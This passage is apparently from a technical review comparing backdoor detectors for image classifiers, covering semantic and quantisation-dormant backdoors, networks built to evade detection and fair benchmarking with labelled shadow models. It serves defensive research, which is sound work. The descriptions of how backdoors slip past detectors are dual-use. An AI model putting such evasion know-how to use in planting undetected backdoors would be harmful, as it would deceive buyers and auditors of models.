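The last two rows show that some label-specific backdoors are harder to find than others. If the attacker stamps only images of the victim class, the network tends to misclassify stamped images of other classes too. The backdoor then behaves partly like a universal one, and Neural Cleanse caught it 94% of the time. In the last row, the attacker prevented this by adding correctly labelled stamped images, as TrojAI's model builders did, and detection fell to 48%.

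CSO helps in most rows, but Neural Cleanse with CSO still flagged 30% of clean CIFAR-10 networks. On a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged 90% of clean networks without CSO and 72% with it, so many of its alarms there would be false. MM-BD with CSO is more useful because it flagged only 4% of clean networks on CIFAR-10 and 12% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Semantic backdoors

A semantic backdoor responds to natural but unusual image content rather than an added pattern. The trigger might be a green car, a car with racing stripes or two particular objects together. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that removing patches or filtering inputs often fails against such backdoors because their triggers look like ordinary image content.

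*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies a semantic backdoor in which the attacker adds a whole category of unrelated images to one class. For example, a network may learn to classify pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse" while still classifying real horses correctly. The buyer has little reason to test it on fruit.

Berta and colleagues propose a defender that is a consumer protection authority posing as a customer. It gives a training company a dataset and exact instructions, then checks the network that comes back. The authority can also train its own reference models with the same data and instructions. The researchers used 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, far fewer than MNTD's 4,096 shadow models. The backdoors used different image categories because the authority wouldn't know which one a dishonest company might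 choose.

The method measures how far the suspect model is from the clean reference models:

1. It runs two models on the same images. For each image, it computes the cosine distance between their logits, 1 − (z₁·z₂)/(|z₁||z₂|), where z₁ and z₂ are the two lists of logits.
2. It takes the standard deviation of these distances over all the images as the distance between the models.
3. It repeats this for every clean reference model and uses the median distance as the suspect model's score.

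Two models with logits of (4, 2, 1) and (8, 4, 2) have a cosine distance of 0 because their logits differ only in scale. Longer training makes the logits grow, which is one way it may cause MNTD to make errors, but this growth does not affect the cosine score.

The authority chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's J on the reference models. J is the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1, so guessing gives 0 on average and a perfect detector gets 1. With 14 backdoored and 14 clean models, a J of 0.86 means the detector classified 26 of the 28 correctly.

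The images can be ordinary test images or images generated from the suspect model. A generated image has to strongly activate a class while having features unlike those of the class's real images. For the network that learned to classify fruit as a horse, some of the images generated for "horse" looked like fruit.

The table gives J for the new method and for K-Arm. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Some of the networks had adversarial training. The authority could request this because it makes clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart.

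| Networks | Test images | Generated images | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, mild adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, strong adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.86 | −0.07 |
| Imagenette, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, mild adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, strong adversarial training | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

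K-Arm's best result, 0.36, means 19 correct answers out of 28. Berta and colleagues think K-Arm fails because a semantic backdoor has no small trigger to find. A badly chosen size limit could also give a J of 0, since K-Arm used its default settings while the new method set its threshold on reference models. But K-Arm's defaults worked perfectly on patches in FeatureRE's tests, which also used CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, so the lack of a small trigger is the more likely explanation, at least for the networks with ordinary training.

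The new method's scores may be slightly too high because Berta and colleagues chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after trying many combinations, partly on the same networks. A harder test used 50 Imagenette networks, including some built to evade detection. The method, trained on 180 reference models, had a J of 0.72 with generated images and 0.48 with test images. K-Arm again scored 0. Universal Litmus Patterns, trained on the same 180 models, scored 0.28, classifying 32 of the 50 networks correctly. This poor result suggests that MNTD, which works in a similar way, might also do poorly, but Berta and colleagues didn't test it.

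Berta and colleagues' method can't replace the other detectors, because it needs the full training set and the training instructions, and someone who downloads a finished network usually has neither. Preparing the reference models also takes about 100 times as much computation as training one network. Like MNTD, the method can mistake a difference in training for a backdoor, for instance if the company trains for fewer passes over the data than agreed. Berta and colleagues consider this less of a problem in their setting, since a company that skimps on training is also cheating its customer.

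### Networks stored at lower precision

Developers often quantise a network before using it, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, report that after quantisation to 8-bit integers, the detection rates of five defences fell to zero, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

The drop was only from 2 detections out of 10 to none. The experiment tested five defences on two backdoored networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on German traffic signs, both with the same small white square as the trigger. At full precision, Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors and the other four defences detected neither. Pandey and Ye report no false-alarm rates on clean networks.

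Before quantisation, the target class in the CIFAR-10 network had a trigger norm of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. Afterwards, every class had a norm of exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye think that rounding the weights creates flat regions where gradients give the search little guidance. Identical norms would also result from a software fault that stopped all gradients from passing through the quantised network, because only the size penalty would then change the mask.

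In simulated 4-bit versions of the networks, Neural Cleanse still detected the traffic-sign backdoor but missed the CIFAR-10 one. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%.

Pandey and Ye recommend scanning a network before quantising it, which is sensible for a buyer who has the full-precision version. But they point out that some attackers design backdoors that stay dormant until quantisation. A scan beforehand could miss those, so the buyer would need to check the quantised network as well.

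### A limit on all detectors

Some backdoors may be impossible for any practical detector to find. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that, under standard assumptions about which problems are computationally hard, no efficient algorithm can reliably detect certain backdoors in image classifiers, even with full access to the weights.

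## What have direct comparisons of these detectors found?

Most direct comparisons come from papers that introduce a new detector, and the new detector usually wins. The older detectors' scores vary so much between papers that their ranking changes. Neural Cleanse has an AUC of 0.54 on CIFAR-10 networks in one comparison, which is hardly better than chance, and 0.80 in another.

### Neural Cleanse against MNTD

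Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same networks they used to test MNTD. The table gives the AUCs.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | MNTD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 0.924 | 0.998 |
| MNIST, blended | 0.899 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.537 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.572 | 0.955 |

MNTD had a large advantage because its backdoored shadow models were made with the same two families of attack as the test models, while Neural Cleanse had no examples of backdoored networks.

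That advantage helps explain MNTD's high scores, but not why Neural Cleanse did so badly on CIFAR-10. The patches covered at most 25 of the 1,024 pixels, which should suit a search for small triggers. Xu and colleagues wrote their own PyTorch version of Neural Cleanse, so an error is possible, but the method worked well on MNIST and also on spoken commands, where its AUCs were 0.91 and 0.97. The problem may be the CIFAR-10 networks, which classified only about 61% of clean images correctly. A small change may be enough to push images into a class that the network has barely learned, which would make the target class stand out less.

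### Competition networks built to evade detection

In *UMA*, Zhao, Li and Chen (2024) list scores for all three detectors on 1,000 networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The networks were split equally among four datasets, and half had universal backdoors triggered by patches or blended patterns. The organisers had trained the backdoored networks to stay close to a clean one in their weights and internal features, which makes them harder to detect.

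| AUC | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | ABS with Ex-Ray | UMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.551 | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.508 | 0.946 |
| Traffic signs | 0.779 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.917 |
| Average | 0.718 | 0.500 | 0.522 | 0.910 |

MNTD averaged 0.625, behind Neural Cleanse. Zhao and colleagues copied this score from the competition's leaderboard instead of running MNTD themselves, because training the shadow models would have taken too much computation. They don't give MNTD's scores by dataset or any details of the shadow models. The leaderboard networks may also not be the same 1,000 networks.

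The abstract of *UMA* mentions 1,700 networks, but the older detectors' scores cover only these 1,000. Zhao and colleagues used the other 700 to test their own method on five more attacks.

For each class, UMA retrains a copy of the network to forget what that class looks like, then searches the copy for a trigger. The retraining should remove the ordinary features that a small adversarial change would exploit, while leaving a planted trigger working. UMA also tests each trigger it finds on a new network trained on the clean test images, and dismisses any that fool that network at least 30% of the time.

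Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of their detector without the forgetting step or the final check. They describe this version as similar to Neural Cleanse, and its results are the closest they give to a Neural Cleanse score for each attack. They used 50 clean and 50 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each trigger.

| Trigger | AUC, similar to Neural Cleanse | AUC, full UMA |
|---|---|---|
| Patch covering 14% of the image | 0.688 | 0.917 |
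| Composite (features of several classes) | 0.503 | 0.832 |
| Reflection | 0.594 | 0.890 |
| Filter | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Frequency pattern | 0.536 | 0.950 |

The high score on filters is surprising because filters change the whole image, and K-Arm caught none of the 20 filter backdoors in FeatureRE's tests. The score may be high because this version compares each class with the others, as Neural Cleanse does. This version can flag a class whose rebuilt trigger is smaller than the rest but still too large for K-Arm's fixed limit.

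### Why K-Arm flagged nothing

K-Arm judged all 1,000 competition networks clean, though half were backdoored. Its AUC of exactly 0.5 on all four datasets suggests that Zhao and colleagues calculated the AUC from K-Arm's yes-or-no verdicts, because a graded score, such as the size of the smallest trigger, would be unlikely to give the same figure four times. K-Arm's triggers may therefore still have tended to be smaller in the backdoored networks.

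Pre-screening may be the cause, because a backdoored network trained to imitate a clean one may have no class whose logit ranks high enough to be kept. If pre-screening removed every arm, K-Arm would have nothing to search and would label every network clean, including backdoored ones. Zhao and colleagues don't report K-Arm's settings or test this explanation.

This order is the reverse of the one Shen and colleagues found on TrojAI networks, where K-Arm had a size limit chosen for that kind of network.

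### Large patches on small digits

Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.924 on MNIST patches in the MNTD paper but only 0.551 on the competition's MNIST networks. Patch size probably explains much of the difference. The patches were at most 5×5 pixels in the MNTD paper and up to 10×10 in the competition, on 28×28 images.

Popovic and colleagues point out that a patch of 10×10 pixels can change one digit into another. Their detector, DeBackdoor, also searches for triggers, but it needs only the network's outputs. It makes random changes to a candidate trigger and keeps those that raise the trigger's success rate. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. On clean MNIST networks, it placed most of its patches in the centre of the image, over the digit. When it identified the wrong target class, that class was always 8, probably because other digits are easy to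 turn into an 8.

DeBackdoor's AUC was 0.9 on the MNIST patches and 1.0 on every other combination of dataset and trigger in the competition. It did better than Neural Cleanse, MNTD, ABS and all 39 competition entries. Popovic and colleagues think Neural Cleanse failed because the trigger it reconstructed for the target class wasn't much smaller than those for the other classes. They think MNTD failed because its shadow models didn't resemble the competition's networks.

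### BARBIE's comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and MNTD alongside their own detector, BARBIE, but left out K-Arm. They trained 200 clean networks for each dataset and 200 backdoored ones for each attack. They gave MNTD 1,024 shadow models with the same architecture and dataset as the test networks. They tuned Neural Cleanse's threshold on networks known to be clean and networks known to be backdoored, but gave BARBIE only known clean ones.

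The table gives results for universal patches. The first number in each cell is the percentage of backdoored networks caught, and the second is the percentage of clean networks flagged.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21 / 8 | 62 / 38 | 100 / 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 / 5 | 41 / 59 | 100 / 4 |
| Imagenette | 10 / 6 | 68 / 28 | 100 / 4 |
| Traffic signs | 0 / 5 | 73 / 27 | 100 / 0.3 |

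MNTD's cut-off flags about half of all the networks, so its true-positive and false-positive rates can't be compared directly with those of Neural Cleanse. Each pair of rates can be roughly converted to an AUC by assuming that the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow normal distributions with equal spread. On MNIST, this gives about 0.66 for Neural Cleanse and 0.67 for MNTD, so the two rank networks about equally well. MNTD does better on Imagenette (0.77 compared with 0.57) but worse on CIFAR-10 (0.37 compared with 0.56). On traffic signs, MNTD's AUC is about 0.80, while Neural Cleanse does worse than guessing.

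On CIFAR-10, MNTD failed on more than patch attacks, flagging more clean networks than backdoored ones for 9 of the 12 attacks. Its shadow models had the right architecture and dataset, so a mismatch in either can't explain the failure. A difference in training might explain it, since Qiu and colleagues reversed MNTD's ranking by training the clean networks for longer.

### Head random probing

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector, HTell, with Neural Cleanse, BARBIE and five others, but not with K-Arm or MNTD.

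HTell examines only the head of the network, usually the last layer or last few layers, which turn features into class scores. It feeds the head random features instead of features from real images. A clean head should assign these to many classes, while a backdoored head tends to favour the target class, because learning the backdoor enlarges the range of features that lead to that class.

For N random inputs, HTell calculates each class's average probability:

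average(i) = (1/N) · Σₙ pₙ(i)

pₙ(i) is the probability that the head gives to class i for input n. In a ten-class network with evenly spread answers, every average is 0.1. If one class averages 0.6 and the threshold is lower than that, HTell flags the network and identifies that class as the target. For one architecture, HTell uses the square root of the summed squares instead of the average, which gives more weight to a few very high probabilities.

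The comparison used 232 clean networks and 1,350 that had been backdoored with many kinds of attack. The table again gives the percentages of backdoored networks caught and clean networks flagged.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | BARBIE | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 / 0 | 95 / 15 | 100 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53 / 18 | 86 / 62 | 98 / 4 |
| Traffic signs | 54 / 13 | 87 / 62 | 99 / 1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61 / 16 | 92 / 68 | 99 / 0 |

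Yu and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 47.19% for Neural Cleanse, which must be a mistake because it is lower than its rate on every dataset. Weighting the four rates by the number of backdoored networks in each dataset gives about 56%.

Yu and colleagues also judged Neural Cleanse more strictly than BARBIE. They counted a Neural Cleanse detection only if it identified the right target class, whereas for BARBIE, flagging the network was enough. To save time on traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, they ran the search only for the suspected target class, a departure from the original method.

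HTell needs no images or gradients and takes about 13 milliseconds per network, but tuning it requires networks already labeled as clean or backdoored. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose its settings and thresholds for each architecture. They used the same networks, plus 65 clean and 970 backdoored ones, to set new thresholds for the other detectors.

### BARBIE's false alarms

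BARBIE wrongly flagged 59% of clean networks in this test, compared with fewer than 4% in its developers' tests. It caught more backdoors than Neural Cleanse, but its false-alarm rate was about four times as high. A buyer would probably prefer Neural Cleanse based on these results, whereas BARBIE's developers found BARBIE to be better.

Yu and colleagues suggest that their clean networks were more varied because they trained them from different random starting points. BARBIE could also have done worse because it had fewer known clean networks to work with. Its developers had 60 for each dataset, while Yu and colleagues had 150 across 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, or seven or eight per combination.

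BARBIE flags networks that fall outside the normal range, and a range based on a small sample is usually too narrow. If n known networks and one new one are all clean and trained alike, the new one has a 2/(n + 1) chance of having the highest or lowest value on any one indicator. That chance is 3.3% with 60 known networks and 25% with seven, and BARBIE checks many indicators, which gives a clean network more chances to fall outside a range. BARBIE widens its ranges to allow for this, but the widening may not be enough with only seven networks.

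### What explains the reversals?

MNTD always learns from networks labelled as clean or backdoored, but this doesn't consistently put it ahead of Neural Cleanse. MNTD did better in its own paper, worse on the competition networks and sometimes better in BARBIE's tests. Labelled networks seem to help only when they resemble the suspect models.

The type of attack explains some results, such as the weakness of Neural Cleanse against large patches on MNIST. But Neural Cleanse's results also vary widely for patches on CIFAR-10. It performed close to chance in the MNTD paper, which used a small network, and caught 8% of backdoored networks in BARBIE's tests, which used VGG-16. In BAN's tests, which used ResNet18, it caught all 20 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 20 clean ones. Architecture is unlikely to explain all of this variation, because in tests by Qiu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse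 succeeded only with VGG19 on CIFAR-10.

The remaining differences include the implementation, how the networks were trained, the size of the patches and how each team set the threshold. None of these comparisons varied them one at a time. Running two implementations of Neural Cleanse on the same networks would show how much the implementation matters.

K-Arm's results may depend heavily on its settings. It missed the semantic backdoors in tests by Berta and colleagues, who used a default β of 10,000 instead of the 100,000 in the original paper. That change probably made little difference, but a size limit or pre-screening rule designed for TrojAI networks could matter much more on small images.

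### Reading the weights directly

A detector can also learn from labelled networks without running them on any images. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, train a classifier directly on the networks' weights. They list all the weights of a network as θ and calculate the probability of a backdoor as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b))

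Logistic regression, a standard linear method, fits w and b to separate known clean networks from known backdoored ones. All the networks must have the same architecture so that each position in the list refers to the same weight.

A network may have tens of millions of weights, far more than the number of labelled networks, so the method first reduces the list:

1. It trains a separate classifier on each block of weights and keeps the 25 blocks that work best on held-out networks.
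2. It tests how well each single weight in those blocks separates the two groups, and keeps the best 1,000.

In most TrojAI rounds, networks with the same architecture started from the same pretrained network. Huster and colleagues subtract the pretrained weights, leaving only the changes from later training. They also divide each block by its standard deviation so that networks whose weights changed more overall don't dominate.

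Sorting the weights helps with networks trained from scratch, whose neurons may be in different orders. For example, two blocks with weights (3, −1, 2) and (2, 3, −1) both become (−1, 2, 3). However, sorting loses each weight's original position.

It isn't clear what the classifier detects. Huster and colleagues found that, in TrojAI's round 11, the average size of the weights separated backdoored from clean networks no better than guessing, although reacting strongly to a small trigger might seem to require larger weights. A more flexible classifier that used the size of the weights in each block was 64% accurate, so the weights contain some evidence of the backdoor or of how the trainers added it.

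### Results on image networks

Reese and colleagues report the method's results on the 2022 competition networks. These networks appear to be the same 1,000 that Zhao and colleagues used, so the table lists the AUCs side by side.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | UMA | Weights, unsorted | Weights, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
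| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The weight classifier did well after sorting, but for each dataset it was trained on about 225 labelled networks and tested on the other 25 from the same source, whereas Neural Cleanse had no labelled networks. According to Popovic and colleagues, the competition's winning entry also used a classifier trained on the weights of its 1,000 labelled networks.

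In TrojAI's round 11, an image-classification round with 288 training networks and three architectures, the linear method had an AUC of 0.99 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.10. The best results from other methods were 0.96 and 0.29. Sorting made detection worse here, lowering the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture. These networks started from shared pretrained weights, so their neurons were probably already in the same order.

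The method was less reliable on object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. In round 10 its AUC of 0.96 matched the best of the other methods, but in round 13 its AUC was 0.52, compared with 0.93 for the best of the others. Round 13 had only about 40 training networks per architecture, compared with 72 in round 10. The smaller training set may have contributed, but it can't explain the failure by itself, because the method worked well with 40 networks per architecture on a language task.

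### TrojAI's overall conclusions

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when a reference set is available. It becomes much less effective on large, complex networks, where a backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out. They rate trigger inversion higher overall, especially for the larger models in the later rounds, although it takes much more computation.

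Yu and colleagues also tested DQ, which looks for a class with unusually large average weights in the last layer. DQ caught 58% of backdoored networks and flagged 16% of clean ones, about the same as Neural Cleanse. It took 0.22 milliseconds per network, while Neural Cleanse took more than an hour on average for traffic signs. But DQ was much less consistent across architectures. In a separate test with eight patches, it caught every backdoored GoogLeNet and none of the backdoored PreactResNet18 networks.

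Weight analysis also doesn't produce a trigger that a defender can inspect or test. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many networks quickly, then trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones. This would save time, but any backdoored network that weight analysis missed would not go on to trigger inversion.

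## How can detectors that need labelled models be compared fairly with those that do not?

On all four datasets of the 2022 detection competition, a classifier trained on the weights of about 225 labelled networks beat Neural Cleanse, which had no labelled networks. Some consider such comparisons unfair because the labels gave the classifier information that a buyer with one suspect model will never have. Others argue that a detector is entitled to use labelled networks because a defender can train them with clean images and enough computing power, as MNTD does.

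### Is it an unfair advantage?

The first view suits the developer Popovic and colleagues describe, who has a single model and can't train others for comparison. They argue that this developer can't learn what a backdoor looks like from examples and has to start from a general description of an attack, such as a small patch that makes the model assign every image to one class. But this developer also has no access to the model's weights and can only run it. MNTD fails their conditions of limited data and a single model, and Neural Cleanse fails the condition of black-box access, so anyone who rejects MNTD as unrealistic for this developer has to reject Neural Cleanse too.

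*LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which introduces a detector called LoRAcle, checks whether extra access makes a comparison meaningless by comparing detectors with a simple method that has the same access. The paper leaves out detectors that need the poisoned training set. In its tests, the attacker poisons 20% of the images and labels them all as the target class. With ten classes, the target class then holds 28% of the data (the poisoned 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%), while every other class holds 8%. Counting labels is enough to reveal the target, and the excluded detectors did no better.

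As a similar control for MNTD, an evaluator could train a very simple classifier on the same shadow models, using only each network's accuracy on clean images or the average size of its logits. If that classifier did as well as MNTD, it would be possible to tell the clean and backdoored networks apart by some difference unrelated to the trigger.

Whether the second view holds depends on the defender. The consumer protection authority that Berta and colleagues imagine specifies the data and the training recipe, so it can make labelled networks that closely match the one it inspects. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) object that training extra models may require too many resources to be realistic for large networks. Shadow models also reflect the defender's guess about the attack. A defender who can make them may legitimately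 use them, but a comparison should count them as a resource, as it does images and access to weights.

### Giving every detector the same labelled models

A fairer comparison would give every detector the same M labelled models and plot its performance as M grows. Each detector would use them in its own way:

| Detector | With M = 0 | With M labelled models |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Flags an anomaly index above 2 | Fits a new threshold for the index |
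| K-Arm | Flags a trigger smaller than 300 | Fits a new size limit |
| MNTD | Can't detect anything | Trains its queries and meta-classifier |

With M = 0, MNTD consists of ten images of random noise and a meta-classifier with random weights. It still returns a score, but the score is arbitrary, so the expected AUC is 0.5. The one-class version also can't be trained, because it needs clean shadow models.

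AUC alone would be a poor measure for this plot because it ignores thresholds, so Neural Cleanse and K-Arm would have the same AUC for every M. The evaluator should also use the M labelled models to set each detector's threshold for, say, 5% false alarms, then measure how many backdoored and clean test networks it flags. If MNTD starts below the other two and overtakes them, the value of M where it does so is the number of labelled models a defender needs before MNTD becomes the better choice.

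Neural Cleanse would probably gain little from more than a few dozen labelled models, because its threshold is the only number to fit. Even with a tuned threshold, it caught only 21% of the backdoored MNIST networks in the BARBIE paper's tests. Tuning the threshold doesn't change how the detector ranks models, so it can't correct a poor ranking. A trigger-search detector could make better use of the labels by training a classifier on the triggers it rebuilds, as TopoTrigger does. The plot could include that version as a separate detector.

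It would also help to report the clean and backdoored models in M separately, because a defender can train clean models without guessing how an attacker will behave.

### Testing on unfamiliar networks

Giving each detector the same number of labelled models isn't enough for a fair comparison if the test networks come from the same batch as those models, because trained detectors and fitted thresholds can both overfit to that batch. The test therefore needs attacks, architectures and training recipes that are missing from the labelled models. It should change these one at a time at first, to show which change caused a failure.

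Training settings deserve particular attention. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors still worked well when the TrojAI evaluators varied the networks' architecture and source data, but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes.

*IDEA* (2026), which looks for backdoors in software agents that operate apps, splits its clean data into three parts. It uses one to fit the detector, one to set the threshold and one for testing, and no app contributes to more than one part. For image classifiers, an evaluator could likewise assign each training recipe to a single part. Every recipe would need both clean and backdoored networks, because otherwise a detector could get the right answer by recognising the recipe.

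The evaluator also has to fix each threshold before scoring the test networks. MNTD's released code instead uses the median of the test scores as its threshold.

### Counting the cost twice

A detector needs some computation in advance and some for each suspect model. Giving every detector labelled models changes the amount needed in advance. Neural Cleanse normally needs no preparation, but to fit a threshold it has to scan all the labelled networks.

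At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured, training 256 MNIST networks takes 51 minutes for either detector. MNTD then needs about 2 minutes to train its meta-classifier, while tuning Neural Cleanse means scanning all 256 networks at 57.21 seconds each, which takes about 4.1 hours. MNTD therefore takes less time both to prepare and to inspect each model. Compared with an untuned Neural Cleanse, MNTD has to inspect about 56 networks before its faster inspection makes up for its preparation time.

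Neural Cleanse could work with fewer labelled networks. Forty would take 8 minutes to train and 38 minutes to scan. The fairest report would give both times for each value of M, so that readers can work out the total time for the number of networks they have to inspect.

Memory can matter as well as time. *LoRA as Oracle* reports that detectors that rebuild triggers used 8.2 times as much peak graphics memory as LoRAcle on a DenseNet, although their memory use was similar on a ResNet-18.

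### When backdoors are rare

If only 10 of the 1,000 networks in a marketplace have backdoors, a detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones is right in only 8% of its alarms. Catching the tenth backdoor would raise that share to just 9%, but lowering the false-alarm rate makes a large difference:

| False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
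|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% |

Small tests can't establish rates this low. If a detector flags none of 20 clean networks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean networks with no false alarms. This is a reason to make more of the test networks clean, since clean networks are also easier to make.

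### The 2025 review of defence evaluation

Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025, almost all from nine leading security and AI conferences. The papers cover many kinds of defence, including some that clean the training data or repair the network.

Most of the datasets were easy. Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, they say that 73% used only those two. This much stronger claim is harder to believe, since most papers used three datasets. About 20% used the full ImageNet.

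Papers typically compared a new defence with five or six older ones, but the newest of the five most popular baselines dates from 2021. Only about 58% of the defences were tested against an attacker who knew about them. Around 5% of papers reported running time. Most didn't discuss what the defence does to a clean network, so a detector's false-alarm rate can go unreported.

The researchers then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four architectures and five attacks. They list 16 defences, although parts of the text give 15. Excluding Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, the successful runs took more than 170 days of computing. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet. Only Metasift, which cleans the data before training, both stopped the attacks on ImageNet and kept the networks accurate. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment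 ten times, the attack success rate varied noticeably for more than half of the defences.

Their test of model detectors was much smaller. They poisoned ten models and tried to identify them with Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN. Successful patch attacks were detectable across architectures, but Narcissus, an attack that leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled, evaded the detectors. The description doesn't mention clean models, so this test can't be used to compare false-alarm rates. The experiments also left out K-Arm and MNTD. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark that evaluated 16 defences under shared settings, left them out too.

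Abad and colleagues recommend testing on varied datasets, architectures and attacks, repeating each experiment, reporting running time and including clean networks. They also want a public list of baseline results, so that researchers don't have to rerun the old defences for each new paper.

Their advice on settings is the most relevant to labelled models. A new defence should use its default settings when the defences it is compared with use theirs, and researchers who tune one defence should put the same effort into tuning the others. The first rule corresponds to M = 0, which MNTD can't satisfy. The second is close to the equal-supervision design, but "effort" is hard to measure. Ten attempts at tuning on 20 labelled networks might take more work than one attempt on 1,000 and still provide far less information.

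In their own experiments, they kept every defence at its default settings. They call this the only fair and realistic option, but admit that it probably underestimates several defences. Using the defaults is realistic for a buyer without labelled models, but it would be a poor test for a marketplace that has the resources to make some.

### How far TrojAI equalised supervision

TrojAI came fairly close to equal supervision because every team in a round had the same labelled networks and was tested on the same hidden ones. The first four image rounds each had between 1,000 and 1,104 training networks. Later rounds in other fields had far fewer, and Reese and colleagues say that some provided only one clean and one backdoored model, to encourage detectors that need little calibration.

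This gave every team the same labels from the programme, but teams could put different amounts of work into using them. The time limit on NIST's server applied only to inspecting test networks, not to preparing a detector. Teams could also submit roughly every 12 hours and see their scores, so those that submitted often learned more about the test set, although the evaluators found no sign in round 4 that any team had exploited this.

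In TrojAI, the hidden networks came from the same source as the labelled ones, which favours detectors that learn from examples. The effect of M, the number of training networks, on performance is also hard to isolate because the tasks and triggers changed between rounds along with M.

The programme built much of what such an experiment would need. For official results, it eventually required software that could retrain itself on a new set of models through a standard interface. An evaluator could use that interface to train each detector on 10, 100 and 1,000 networks from one round and test it on the same hidden set each time.

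*No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a simpler rule used in the Rayan AI contest, where detectors had to work from the model's parameters and clean images amounting to 1% of the training set. This rule makes access equal at inspection time, but it excludes defenders who have more access.

### Calibrating on clean shadow models

A detector can also use shadow models without guessing how attackers behave. The certified backdoor detector in *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) trains only clean shadow models and uses them only to set its detection threshold.

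CBD gives each network a score called the local dominant probability. It takes one correctly classified image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise added, and records the share of copies that the network assigns to each class. It averages these shares over the images, and the largest average is the score.

In a simplified example with four classes, a clean network classifies the noisy copies of each image in that image's own class, so every class's average is 0.25. Suppose a backdoored network moves 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes to the target. The target's average is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55. The copies move because a trigger that survives noise has a large region around it that the network classifies as the target. If the trigger is also a small change, that region extends to the clean images nearby.

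Real clean networks don't score this neatly. Those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with ten classes, averaged about 0.44 instead of 0.1, so the detector needs to know what is normal. CBD trains N clean shadow models on a small set of images and computes

p = 1 − (1 + c)/(N + 1)

where c is the number of shadow models that score below the suspect model. It raises an alarm if p is at most 0.05. With 100 shadow models, the suspect has to score higher than at least 95 of them. This method is called conformal prediction, and it doesn't require the scores to follow a normal distribution, unlike the usual justification for Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2.

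Poorly trained shadow models can have unusually high scores, which raise the threshold and make CBD miss backdoors. CBD can therefore treat the m highest scores as outliers. With m = 20, it flags a suspect model whose score is higher than those of only 76 of the 100 shadow models.

Xiang and colleagues compared CBD with all three of the older detectors on traffic signs, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using 20 backdoored networks for each of three kinds of trigger:

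| Detector | How it got its threshold | Backdoored networks caught, average | Clean networks flagged, by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Default | 68% | 20%, 40%, 20% |
| K-Arm | Labelled networks | 83% | 5%, 5%, 5% |
| MNTD | Labelled networks | 36% | 5%, 5%, 5% |
| CBD score alone | Labelled networks | 89% | 5%, 5%, 5% |
| CBD, m = 0 | 100 clean shadow models | 78% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
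| CBD, m = 20 | 100 clean shadow models | 89% | 0%, 0%, 25% |

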